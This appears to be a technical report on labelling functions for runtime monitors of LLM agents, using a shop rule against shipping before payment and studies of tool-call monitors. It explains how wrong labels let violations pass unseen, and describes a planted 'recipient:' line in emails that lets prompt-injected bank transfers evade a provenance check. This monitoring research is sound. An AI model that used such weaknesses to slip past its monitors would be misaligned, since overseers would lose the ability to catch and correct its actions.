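# Labelling functions for AI monitors: how rules, classifiers and language models turn outputs into logical propositions, and how they err

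## What a labelling function does for a monitor

A labelling function turns the raw record of a system's behaviour into statements that are either true or false. Programs that check an AI system against a logical rule need one because the rule refers only to plain statements ("payment confirmed", "parcel dispatched"), while the record consists of chat messages, tool calls and database replies. The checking program receives only the labels, not the messages themselves.

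Such a program is a monitor. The field that studies monitors, runtime verification, checks individual runs of a system, live or from logs, instead of proving before release that the system will behave. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) broadly defines a monitor as a device that takes in a finite trace, the step-by-step record of a run, and returns a verdict.

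The example throughout is a rule from a customer-service case in Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*: do not ship the product until payment is confirmed. An online shop might use a large language model as its sales agent. The agent chats with customers and can call tools, which are software functions that look up a payment or dispatch a parcel. Shipping and taking payment are both acceptable in themselves and only their order matters, so a filter that inspects one message at a time cannot detect a violation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a framework that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, and tests it in retail customer service and airline ticket reservation.

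### From messages to propositions

An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given step, and it is the smallest unit of a monitored rule. The example needs two:

- *ship*: the agent orders the dispatch of the parcel at this step.
- *paid*: the payment service has confirmed the payment for this order, at this step or an earlier one.

A step consists of one input to the agent (a customer's message or a tool's reply) and one output from it (a message or a tool call). Alamdari and colleagues, whose monitoring system TRAC uses this scheme, define a labelling function as a mapping of the type

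L: (I × O)^+ → 2^P

Here I is the set of possible inputs, O is the set of possible outputs, and I × O is the set of all input-output pairs. The raised plus sign means a sequence of one or more pairs, so the function takes the whole conversation so far as its input. P is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. If P = {ship, paid}, the labeller outputs one of four subsets after each step: the empty set, {ship}, {paid} or {ship, paid}. This turns a trace of raw text into a trace of sets, and the monitor receives only the sets.

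A labelling function can decide some propositions from the last input-output pair alone. A call to the dispatch tool is a dispatch whatever came before it. Other propositions depend on earlier turns. When the agent dispatches the parcel, *paid* still holds because the payment was confirmed earlier, even if the conversation has since moved on. Short replies also depend on context, so "yes, all done" confirms a payment only if the question before it was about payment for this order rather than last month's. The general reason, according to Alamdari and colleagues, is that a single output of a language model often provides only a partial observation of the relevant propositions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, build this distinction into a monitor for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules over several turns. Some of its propositions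 describe the user's current message, some describe the current reply, and others summarise the dialogue, for instance whether an objective that the user set earlier is still active.

The definition doesn't specify which propositions to choose, and Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose badly. One is to pick a proposition that already contains the verdict. If the labeller decided at each step whether "the agent followed the payment policy", the formula would only repeat the labeller's conclusion. The other is to pick surface cues, whose meaning shifts with the wording. It is easy to check whether the word *paid* occurs, but it occurs in "I haven't paid yet" and not in "the money is through".

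### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a formal language for rules about the order of events. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with a few operators that range over steps:

- ○a, "next a": a holds at the next step.
- ◇a, "eventually a": a holds now or at some later step.
- □a, "always a": a holds now and at every later step.
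- a U b, "a until b": b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step before that one.

The shipping rule then reads

(¬ship U paid) ∨ □¬ship

The formula says that either the agent does not ship until payment is confirmed, or it never ships at all. The second half is needed because ¬ship U paid requires payment to arrive eventually, so a customer who changed their mind and never paid would cause a violation even though the agent did nothing wrong. The combination is called weak until, and *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, lists it among the common variations of LTL. The second half makes no difference to this rule's verdicts in a live monitor, since payment might still come. It matters when an auditor checks whether the finished conversation about an abandoned order complied.

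The formula also permits *ship* and *paid* at the same step. That is harmless here because each step's input precedes its output, so the confirmation comes in before the dispatch order goes out. If each step covered a longer period, such as a day, the set {ship, paid} would no longer show which came first.

Translating an English rule into a formula can also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The shipping formula is short enough to check by hand, but the translation from the conversation into *ship* and *paid* remains uncertain.

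### Three verdicts, and how progression reaches them

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor has only the steps so far. In *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed three truth values to handle this. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace fulfils the rule, "violated" if none does, and "not yet decided" otherwise. They argued that two values would mislead. If the rule is that p must never occur, for example, "true" would be premature while p has not occurred, since the next step might break the rule. Another of their examples is that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. Once the call has come without a prior incident, that rule is true whatever follows. The shipping rule has almost the same form.

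A monitor can compute these verdicts with an automaton that it builds in advance from the formula. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression, which rewrites the rule after each step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The rewriting follows a handful of equations. An atomic proposition becomes True if it is in the current label set and False if it is not. "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the parts under them progress. For the two temporal operators in the shipping rule, with prg(a) for the progressed form of a:

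- □a becomes prg(a) ∧ □a.
- a U b becomes prg(b) ∨ (prg(a) ∧ (a U b)).

The formula "always a" holds if a holds now and "always a" holds from the next step. The formula "a until b" holds if b holds now. Otherwise, a must hold now and "a until b" must hold from the next step.

Here is a run of the sales agent with correct labels:

| Step | Input and output | Labels | Rule for the rest of the trace | Verdict |
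|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer orders a lamp; agent sends a payment link | { } | (¬ship U paid) ∨ □¬ship | Not yet decided |
| 2 | Customer writes "sent it just now"; agent queries the payment service | { } | (¬ship U paid) ∨ □¬ship | Not yet decided |
| 3 | Payment service returns "pending"; agent asks the customer to wait | { } | (¬ship U paid) ∨ □¬ship | Not yet decided |
| 4 | Payment service returns "confirmed"; agent asks for the address | {paid} | True | Satisfied |
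| 5 | Customer gives the address; agent calls the dispatch tool | {paid, ship} | True | Satisfied |

At step 1 the label set is empty, so *paid* becomes False and ¬ship becomes True. The left half becomes False ∨ (True ∧ (¬ship U paid)), which simplifies to ¬ship U paid, and the right half becomes True ∧ □¬ship, which simplifies to □¬ship. The rule is therefore unchanged, and the same happens at steps 2 and 3. At step 4 *paid* becomes True, which makes the left half True and therefore the whole formula True.

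If the agent had dispatched the lamp at step 3, the label set would have been {ship}. *paid* and ¬ship would both be False, making both halves of the formula False, so the monitor would report a violation at that step.

Bartocci and colleagues note that a monitor normally cannot retract or revise a verdict of this type. In the table, nothing remains of the rule after step 4, so the dispatch at step 5 could not change the outcome. A minor limitation of progression is that for some formulas, though not the shipping rule, it keeps returning "not yet decided" even though the outcome is already settled. For example, □p ∧ ◇¬p contradicts itself and can never be satisfied, but progression leaves it unchanged as long as p holds.

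### Where the labels come from

Researchers in classical runtime verification paid little attention to labels, because whether a program has called a function needs little interpretation. Bartocci and colleagues describe instrumentation, which is extra code that records a running program's function calls, variable writes and memory operations and passes them to the monitor as events. They do distinguish an event's name from the process that detects it. For example, an event *temperatureLimit* may stand for a sensor reading at or above 20°C.

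Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, explain that the standard approach assumes a proposition is false if it is absent from the trace. This assumption is safe when the monitor has complete information. In their case study, a simulated rover inspects a nuclear site and may not return to base unless gamma radiation is present. On a sample trace that contains a return but no gamma label, the standard monitor reports a violation. It would report the same if the radiation had been there and the sensor had failed, because a set of propositions has no way to record that a proposition is unknown.

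Free text makes the assumption much harder to defend. A program's state comes as predefined variables, whereas, as Li and colleagues point out, objectives and requests in a dialogue have to be abstracted from open-ended language. For example, the customer at step 2 claims to have paid, but a hurried reader could take this for a confirmation. Ferrando (2025) observes in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that a language model's full reasoning state is inaccessible, which leaves the monitor with only the model's outputs and a few internal signals such as probabilities. A monitor for conversations therefore needs a step that interprets the text. TemporalGuard, which appears in *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, has this structure, mapping messages to atomic propositions and then checking temporal rules over them.

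Almost any mechanism that maps a context to values can serve as a labelling function, and Alamdari and colleagues include reward models, unit tests and human feedback among the candidates. The three kinds that matter most in this report are rules, classifiers and language models. Each could decide whether *paid* is true for the sales agent.

An inspection rule is ordinary code that reads structured parts of the record. It marks *paid* true once the payment tool has returned the status "confirmed" with the right order number. Because it doesn't read the chat, the customer's "sent it just now" can't cause it to mark *paid* true, but it also misses a payment that a colleague confirms by email.

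A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples. It takes the recent messages and returns a score, such as 0.93, for "payment has been confirmed". The monitor takes only true or false as input, so someone must also choose a threshold for converting the score.

A prompted language model gets the conversation and a yes-or-no question in plain English, such as "Has the payment service confirmed the payment for this order?" This needs no training data and handles phrasings that nobody foresaw, but the model's answer may depend on how the developer words the question.

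### How labels can be wrong

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it assigns all the relevant propositions and never assigns an incorrect one. A false positive occurs when the labeller marks a false proposition true, for example *paid* at step 2 because of the customer's claim. A missed case occurs when it marks a true proposition false, for example because it overlooks the confirmation at step 4. Both terms refer to labels. For verdicts, a false alarm is a wrong verdict of "violated", and a missed violation is one that the monitor fails to report. Either kind of labelling error can cause either kind of verdict error, depending on the proposition's place in the formula.

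To count such errors, evaluators compare the labeller's output with reference labels, which they assume are correct and take from people or from the system's recorded state. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the labeller marks true, and specificity is the share of false cases that it marks false. Suppose *paid* holds at 100 of 1,000 steps, and the labeller marks 90 of those 100 true and 882 of the other 900 false. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 98%, yet 18 of the 108 steps it marks *paid*, or one in six, are wrong. This is because false cases are nine times as common as true ones, so even a 2% error rate among them produces many of the *paid* labels.

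Both figures describe a labeller at the time of the test. Semantic drift is a change over time in what a label applies to, even though the proposition's name and the form of the rule stay the same. Suppose the shop starts to offer payment in instalments, and the payment service now returns "confirmed" as soon as a lender approves the customer, weeks before any money arrives. The inspection rule for *paid* still runs without error messages, but it now marks approved loans as payments.

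## How one wrong label becomes a wrong verdict

The proof that TRAC's final verdicts are correct assumes a perfect labelling function. Given one, a "violated" verdict means that no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the LTL formula, and a "satisfied" verdict means that no continuation can violate it. This result, Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Alamdari and colleagues, holds for any LTL formula and any conversation so far. The proof is short because Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone had already shown that progression is sound for three-valued LTL.

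Even when the labeller is imperfect, the verdict is correct about the label sets. "Violated" then means that no continuation of the labelled trace can satisfy the formula, whatever happened in the conversation. Every wrong final verdict therefore comes from at least one wrong label, but many wrong labels don't change the verdict, such as a false *ship* after the customer has paid. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which wrong labels lead to wrong verdicts. Its condition is a perfect labeller, which excludes one that errs once in a million steps as well as one that labels at random.

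### Four errors in the shipping rule

A labeller can make four errors on the shipping rule, (¬ship U paid) ∨ □¬ship. In the lamp conversation, the payment service confirms payment at step 4 and the agent ships the lamp at step 5.

Suppose the agent writes at step 1 that it will ship the lamp once payment arrives, and the labeller marks *ship*. The label set is {ship}, so the monitor reports a violation. This is a false alarm, because the agent had only described what it would do later.

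A missed *paid* can also cause a false alarm, but only if the labeller misses it at both step 4 and step 5. *Paid* stays true from step 4 onwards, so a labeller that overlooks the confirmation can still add the label at step 5. If it doesn't, the label set at step 5 is {ship} and the monitor reports a violation in a compliant run.

Suppose the agent breaks the rule by dispatching the lamp at step 3, while the payment is pending. If the labeller misses *ship*, perhaps because the agent used a new courier's tool, the label set is empty and the formula does not change. One step later, the payment goes through and the monitor reports "satisfied".

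A false *paid* hides the same violation in a different way. At step 2, the labeller mistakes the customer's "sent it just now" for confirmation of payment and sets *paid* to True, which makes the whole formula True. Even if the labeller correctly marks *ship* when the agent dispatches the lamp at step 3, the dispatch doesn't count as a violation because the formula is already satisfied.

| Wrong label | Effect on the rule | Possible wrong verdict | Harmless if |
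|---|---|---|---|
| False *ship* | Becomes False | False alarm | The labeller has already marked *paid*, or marks it at the same step |
| Missed *paid* | Stays in force, then becomes False at dispatch | False alarm | The labeller marks *paid* by the time of dispatch |
| Missed *ship* | Stays unchanged | Missed violation | The payment came first |
| False *paid* | Becomes True | Missed violation | The agent waits for the real payment anyway |

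The false *paid* is the worst of these errors. A false alarm prompts someone to look at the run. A missed *ship* hides one dispatch but leaves the rule in force, so the monitor can still catch a second parcel that goes out before payment. After a false *paid*, no later dispatch can count as a violation, even if every later label is correct. A false *paid* also has more opportunities to hide a dispatch. If the dispatch happens at step 50, the labeller must miss *ship* at that step to hide it, but a false *paid* at any of the 50 steps is enough.

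Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe the same effect in reinforcement learning. A reward machine is an automaton that uses labels to track an agent's progress through a task. If a program estimates the machine's state by updating its previous estimate with each new label, one error carries over into all later estimates.

A false *paid* leaves some evidence. TRAC records each step at which the formula changed, with the input, output, labels and rewritten formula. Alamdari and colleagues call this record a witness. A reviewer who opened it would see the customer's message next to the label *paid*, but reviewers have little reason to open the record of a run that the monitor reported as satisfied. A missed *ship* leaves no entry because it doesn't change the formula.

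The reliability of each verdict depends on only two of the four error rates. A wrong "satisfied" requires a false *paid* or a missed *ship*, and a wrong "violated" requires a false *ship* or a missed *paid*. A shop that worries more about unpaid dispatches than about false alarms therefore needs a labeller with high specificity for *paid* and high sensitivity for *ship*.

### How small error rates add up

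Suppose the labeller wrongly marks a false proposition true with probability e at each step, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one false positive in n steps is then

1 − (1 − e)^n

For a proposition that must never hold, such as "the agent reveals another customer's address", a single false positive causes a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1% per step, the chance of a false alarm over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 0.1% it is 9.5%. To keep that chance below 1%, the labeller would need a specificity of about 99.99%. The language models that Alamdari and colleagues tested labelled propositions with 77% to 99% accuracy, so an error rate of 1% matches the best of these results.

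The same formula applies to a false *paid*. If the customer hasn't paid and the false-positive rate is 1% at each step, the labeller will have wrongly discharged the rule by step 50 in about 40% of runs. Suppose the agent dispatches without payment at step 50, and the labeller detects 95% of dispatches. The monitor catches the violation only if the rule is still in force and the labeller marks *ship*, which has a probability of 0.605 × 0.95, or about 57%. Every step before the dispatch adds to the risk of a false *paid*, whereas the chance of missing the dispatch stays at 5% however long the conversation lasts.

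False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 violates a rule, and that the monitor catches 95% of violations but also flags 9.5% of clean runs. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 violate the rule and produce 95 alarms. The other 99,900 produce about 9,490 false alarms. About 1% of all alarms are correct, so a reviewer has to read roughly a hundred to find one violation.

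If 1 run in 10 contained a violation, about 53% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The share of real alarms in a test set with many violations is therefore a poor guide to the share in operation. For about half the alarms to be real when only 1 run in 1,000 contains a violation, at most about 0.1% of clean runs can raise an alarm. If each run has 100 steps, the false-positive rate per step can be at most about 0.001%.

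### How the operators change the effect of an error

Whether a false positive or a missed case does the damage depends on where the proposition stands in the formula.

| Rule | Effect of a false positive | Effect of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| □p, "always p" | Missed violation | False alarm |
| □¬p, "never p" | False alarm | Missed violation |
| ◇p, "eventually p" | Wrong "satisfied" | No verdict yet; false alarm when an auditor checks the finished run |
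| □(p → ◇q), error on p | False alarm in an audit, unless q follows | Missed violation |
| □(p → ◇q), error on q | Missed violation | False alarm in an audit, unless the labeller marks a later q |

Negation swaps the two columns, as the first two rows show. With "eventually p", a single false positive makes the monitor permanently report the rule as satisfied. A missed case can't make a live monitor report a violation, because p might still occur, and the labeller may detect p if it holds again later.

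The last two rows concern response rules, which require every p to be followed by a q at the same step or later. For example, every complaint must eventually get a reply. When the labeller marks a complaint but no reply at some step, progression turns the rule into ◇reply ∧ □(complaint → ◇reply), which is the original rule plus a requirement for a reply. The next step marked as a reply removes that requirement. If the labeller wrongly marks a complaint, the monitor therefore requires a reply when there is nothing to reply to. A wrongly marked reply cancels the requirement for every complaint still waiting, because the formula doesn't record which reply belongs to which complaint.

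A three-valued monitor never reaches a final verdict on a rule that every complaint must eventually get a reply, because a reply or a new complaint may always come later. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) describes a four-valued version that splits "not yet decided" into "presumably true", when no complaint is awaiting a reply, and "presumably false", when one is. A wrong label can switch the verdict between these two, but the rule stays in force, so the monitor can still catch the next unanswered complaint.

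A monitor can reach a definite verdict when a property has a deadline. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) studies a simulated underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipeline, it must find it again within a deadline set between 5 and 30 seconds. Otherwise the monitor declares the vehicle lost, and a ship's crew has to recover it. A false alarm wastes the crew's effort, while a missed violation may leave the vehicle somewhere dangerous to surface, such as near a busy port.

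The deadline makes the monitor robust to missed sightings but vulnerable to false ones. The figures here assume one reading per second and independent errors. With a 5-second limit, a false alarm requires the detector to miss a visible pipeline six times in a row. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance of this for any given six readings is 1 in 64 million. But a single false sighting restarts the wait. With a 30-second limit and a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false sighting in 30 readings is 26%.

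Ruchkin and colleagues developed a method for calculating such error rates before anyone builds the monitor. It uses the structure of the formula to break the probability of a wrong verdict into probabilities that can be estimated from labelled detector data. In the simulation, the estimates were as good as those from the monitor's own output, and better when data were scarce. They depended on accurate assumptions about which detector readings are independent.

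Other researchers look for rules whose verdicts stay correct despite a faulty record. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models four kinds of fault: a step is lost, a step appears twice, two neighbouring steps swap places, or a step's set of labels is replaced by a different set. Repeating a step doesn't affect the shipping rule, but a swap can make a compliant run look like a violation if the log then lists the dispatch before the confirmation. This fault is realistic, as Kauffman and colleagues report that data from a Mars rover arrives out of order, with some low-priority messages days late.

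An empty label set leaves the shipping rule unchanged, so losing a step has the same effect on the rule as missing the only proposition at that step. *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, by Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, presents an algorithm that determines whether an LTL formula can still be soundly monitored when events go missing. The shipping rule would fail such a test, because losing the dispatch step hides the violation.

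Wrong labels in general belong to Ferguson and colleagues' last category, in which one label set replaces another. Kauffman and colleagues call a rule immune to a fault if the fault can't change its verdict, and they prove that a rule is immune to one occurrence of a fault exactly when it is immune to any number. Enough replacements can turn any labelled trace into any other of the same length, so a rule whose verdict depends on the labels can't be immune to arbitrary labelling errors. Immunity can be guaranteed only if some errors are ruled out, for example if the labeller never marks *paid* falsely.

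### When errors are correlated

The calculations so far assume that errors at different steps are independent. This is usually wrong for learned labellers. The 2024 paper on reward machines by Li and colleagues shows that errors from repeated queries of one model are correlated, and that ignoring this can lead to dangerous behaviour. For example, if mud covers the underwater vehicle's sonar, the vehicle misses the pipeline at all six readings, and the figure of 1 in 64 million no longer applies.

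Correlation between a labeller's errors can make false alarms less frequent. In an extreme case, 1% of conversations contain a phrase that causes the labeller to mislabel every step, and the labeller makes no errors in the other 99%. The average false-positive rate is still 1% per step, but only 1% of 100-step conversations raise a false alarm, compared with 63% if the errors were independent.

For missed violations, the more dangerous correlation is between the labeller's errors and the agent's. The customer's "sent it just now" may cause both errors, so that the agent ships without payment and the labeller marks *paid*. Suppose the agent ships without payment in 1 run out of 1,000 and the labeller marks *paid* falsely in 1 run out of 100. All the violations could fall within that 1%, and the monitor would then catch none of them even though the labeller gets *paid* right in 99% of runs.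 The risk is presumably highest when the same language model acts as both agent and labeller. The labeller's specificity across all conversations would not reveal the problem, so an evaluator would have to measure specificity on the runs in which the agent shipped without payment.

### Resetting the monitor after a verdict

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version of TRAC can be too strict, because one wrong label can determine the verdict for the rest of the run. Their variant TRAC_R restores the original formula for the next step after reporting "violated" or "satisfied", so it can also count how often an agent breaks a rule.

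The reset works well against a false *paid*. If the labeller wrongly marks *paid* at step 2, the monitor reports "satisfied" and restores the rule. At step 3 the payment service returns "pending" and the agent dispatches the lamp. The label set is {ship}, so the monitor reports the violation. With the reset, only the labels at the dispatch step matter. In the earlier example with a dispatch at step 50, the chance of catching the violation rises from 57% to 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%.

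Rewriting the rule achieves the same without a reset. Since *paid* stays true once the customer has paid, the shipping rule is equivalent to □(ship → paid), "whenever the agent ships, payment has been confirmed". With correct labels, the two formulas always agree on whether a run contains a violation. If *paid* is wrongly labelled true at step 2, they differ, because progression leaves □(ship → paid) in place, so the monitor still checks the dispatch at step 3.

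Both methods require the labeller to recognise an earlier payment at dispatch. If a developer defined *paid* as "the confirmation arrives at this step", the labels in the compliant run would be {paid} at step 4 and {ship} at step 5. After a reset at step 4, the monitor would report a violation at step 5. Even with the original definition, a labeller that marks *paid* at step 4 but misses it at step 5 causes a false alarm. The basic monitor would avoid this because it would already have discharged the rule.

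A reset doesn't help if the labeller repeats its mistake. The customer's claim is still in the conversation at step 3, so a labeller that reads the whole history may mark *paid* again. A reset also doesn't prevent false alarms. If a proposition must never hold and the labeller has a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is still 63%, although a reviewer can now tell a run with one alarm from a run with twenty.

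The monitor never resets for response rules, because a reset requires a final verdict and these rules never reach one. Resetting can also distort the count of violations. In Alamdari and colleagues' logistics test, one rule allows a truck to load a given package at most once. The second loading violates the rule and triggers a reset, so the monitor treats the third loading as the first and doesn't count it as a violation.

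### Requiring the label in two of three steps

Another remedy is to accept a proposition only if the labeller marked it in at least two of the last three steps. If errors are independent and occur at 1% of steps, the chance of two or three errors in a given group of three is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The groups overlap, so they can't be treated as independent over a whole run. Counting the pairs of steps that fall in the same group gives about a 2% chance of a false alarm over 100 steps, compared with 63% without the requirement. The chance that a false *paid* has discharged the rule by step 50 falls from 40% to about 1%.

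This works only for propositions that stay true for several steps. *Paid* stays true, but *ship* is true only at the step when the agent calls the dispatch tool. A monitor that required *ship* in two of three steps would miss every dispatch, even with a perfect labeller.

For *paid*, the requirement causes a delay. The payment service confirms at step 4 and the agent dispatches the lamp at step 5, so the monitor accepts *paid* in time only if the labeller marks it at both steps. A labeller with 95% sensitivity fails to do this in about 10% of runs, and each failure causes a false alarm. Without the requirement, a false alarm occurs only if the labeller misses *paid* at both steps, which happens in 0.25% of runs. With the requirement, an agent that dispatched the lamp at the same step as the confirmation would trigger a false alarm every time.

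The drop from 1% to 0.03% also depends on the errors being independent. If the labeller treats the customer's "sent it just now" as a confirmation and the message stays in its input, it will probably make the same mistake at the next two steps. If it always repeated its errors, the requirement would only delay the false *paid* by one step.

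## Inspection rules that read propositions from tool calls

An inspection rule checks the tool-call log, not the chat, so a customer's claim to have paid can't affect its result. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same log, but its accuracy depends on what the log records and who can write to it.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested such rules by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor. They ran no agent or language model themselves. Most of their recordings come from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step.

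The study uses five general policies, each of which requires an approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The policy for deletions is

□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

Here ∀a means "for every action a" and ◆ means "now or at some earlier step". MonPoly's language, metric first-order temporal logic, adds such variables to the temporal operators, along with time limits such as "within the last 24 hours". The policy resembles □(ship → paid), except that *paid* had to stay true after the payment. Because ◆ covers earlier steps, *approved* only needs to be true at the step when the approval comes in.

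### Names, arguments and provenance fields

For the five general policies, the labeller looks for certain strings in the tool's name. For example, it marks *destructive* if the name contains "delete", "cancel" or "purge", and *approved* if it contains "confirm", "authorize" or "verify". One STAC chain consists of the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The labeller ignores the first two, marks *approved* at the third and *destructive* at the fourth, and the monitor reports nothing. STAC contains only attacks, so the monitor has missed one. The labeller marks *approved* when the agent calls a confirmation tool, whether or not a person agreed.

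Names are also too coarse to separate a normal bank transfer from a fraudulent one. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number is in the transaction list. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. To tell them apart, the labeller reads the payee from the call's argument and checks where the account number came from, which is called its provenance. The policy becomes

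□∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))

The labeller marks *known_payee* for an account number if an earlier message contains the word "recipient" or "sender" followed by a colon and that number. It uses a similar pattern for emails, marking the recipient as a known contact if the address appears in an earlier tool result after a field name such as "participants" or "owner".

### How many attacks the monitor caught

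The AgentDojo figures below are for runs by the model GPT-4o. R-Judge is a third benchmark, with 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Runs | Policy | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all areas | Five general policies | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | Five general policies | 71.8% | No harmless runs |
| R-Judge | Five general policies | 23.6% | 16.3% |
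| AgentDojo, banking | Approval for any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentDojo, office work | Approval for any export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| AgentDojo, office work | Known recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The 29.3% false-alarm rate comes from only 123 harmless runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. Even 22.0% is too high for automatic blocking. If 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 420 would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general policies to select runs for human review.

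The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so *approved* is never true and the deletion policy reduces to "never delete anything". A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. Many of the alarms on harmless runs are correct under the written policy, because the agent did move money without a recorded approval. They are false alarms only if the aim is to detect attacks. Checking the payee's provenance helps because the logs contain some of that information.

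Three other checkers, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged 347 STAC chains, the same number as MonPoly. This agreement leaves little doubt about the logic, but it doesn't test the labels, because all four programs received the same ones.

### Substring errors

The labeller's first list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". The labeller therefore marked *approved* whenever the agent called invite_user_to_slack or remove_user_from_slack, which happened 595 times. Under the operator ◆, an approval still counts at every later step, so each of these calls switched off all five policies for the rest of the run, much as a mistaken *paid* label discharges the original shipping rule. After the correction, detection in the Slack runs rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

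The string "transaction" caused the opposite problem. It was meant to match payments but also matched get_most_recent_transactions, which only reads data. Kekatos and colleagues then excluded all tools whose names begin with words such as "get", "list" or "read".

To measure the remaining errors, they labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the detection results. With five classes of risky action, this gives 270 yes-or-no decisions, of which 32 should be "yes". The keyword rules correctly gave "yes" for 27 of those 32 and wrongly gave "yes" in 3 other cases. Their sensitivity is therefore 84% and their specificity about 99%, and 90% of their "yes" answers were correct.

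These rates count each tool once, however often agents call it. A keyword rule that misclassifies a tool because of its name will misclassify every call to that tool, so a single popular tool can account for most of the rule's errors.

More accurate labels also didn't make the monitor more precise. When the researchers replaced the keyword labels of the 54 tools with their own, detection on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the share of harmless runs flagged rose from 29.3% to 43.9%. The new labels identified more risky actions, and the monitor flagged the legitimate ones too because the log still contained no approvals.

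### Events that the log doesn't record

If a customer approves a transfer by phone and the log has no field for approvals, every labeller that reads the log will miss the approval. The monitor then treats *approved* as false, like any other proposition missing from the trace.

Kekatos and colleagues counted how often the benchmarks record what their policies need. Explicit approvals occur in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. None of the three benchmarks has real timestamps or a structured record of how the system's state changed. This made two kinds of policy impossible to evaluate on the recorded runs:

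- Policies that require an approval for the specific action. The AgentDojo banking runs, 1,545 in total, contain no call that could count as an approval.
- Policies with time limits, such as "export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours". The researchers could test these only on logs that they had written themselves, which shows that MonPoly can handle such rules but not how well they detect real violations.

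Adding a field would not be enough for AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy tells the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gives permission before the change. They propose that benchmarks let the user answer the agent's proposals and log twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval number and the state before and after.

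### Text that an attacker can write

The rule for *known_payee* treats any account number that follows "recipient:" or "sender:" as known. An attacker who can get text into the agent's inbox can write such a line. Kekatos and colleagues added one line with the attacker's account number to each of the 403 banking attacks that the monitor had flagged, and 94% of them then passed as transfers to a known payee. The same method worked on 99% of 203 attacks by email. It failed when the line mentioned the account in an ordinary sentence, because the pattern didn't match. The method doesn't require the agent to react to the added line.

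The repaired rule accepts an account number only if it comes from the reply to a lookup that the agent made. With this repair, the planted line never succeeded, and no other result changed. The repair doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup. An attacker might also send the customer one cent, which would presumably put a real entry into the transaction list.

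Without the planted line, the two versions of the rule flagged the same number of attacks and the same number of harmless runs, so measuring sensitivity and specificity on ordinary logs would have shown no difference between the safe rule and the unsafe one.

### What Agent-C's 100% conformance assumes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs, achieved 100% conformance in all its tests. Agent-C translates the policy and the calls so far into first-order logic. It then checks whether the run could still comply after the proposed call, using a solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true. If the run could not comply, the language model must generate a different call. On retail tasks with the model Qwen3-32B, conformance was 38% without a guard and 77% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each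 call against the policy in English.

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C lets through only calls that the solver accepts. The paper proves that every run that ends normally complies with the written specification. Whether a run also complies with the shop's actual policy depends on how the specification obtains its facts.

Some facts come from functions that the tools' developers write to query the database. One such function checks whether a refund goes to the payment method used for the order. Agent-C assumes that the answers are correct and that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

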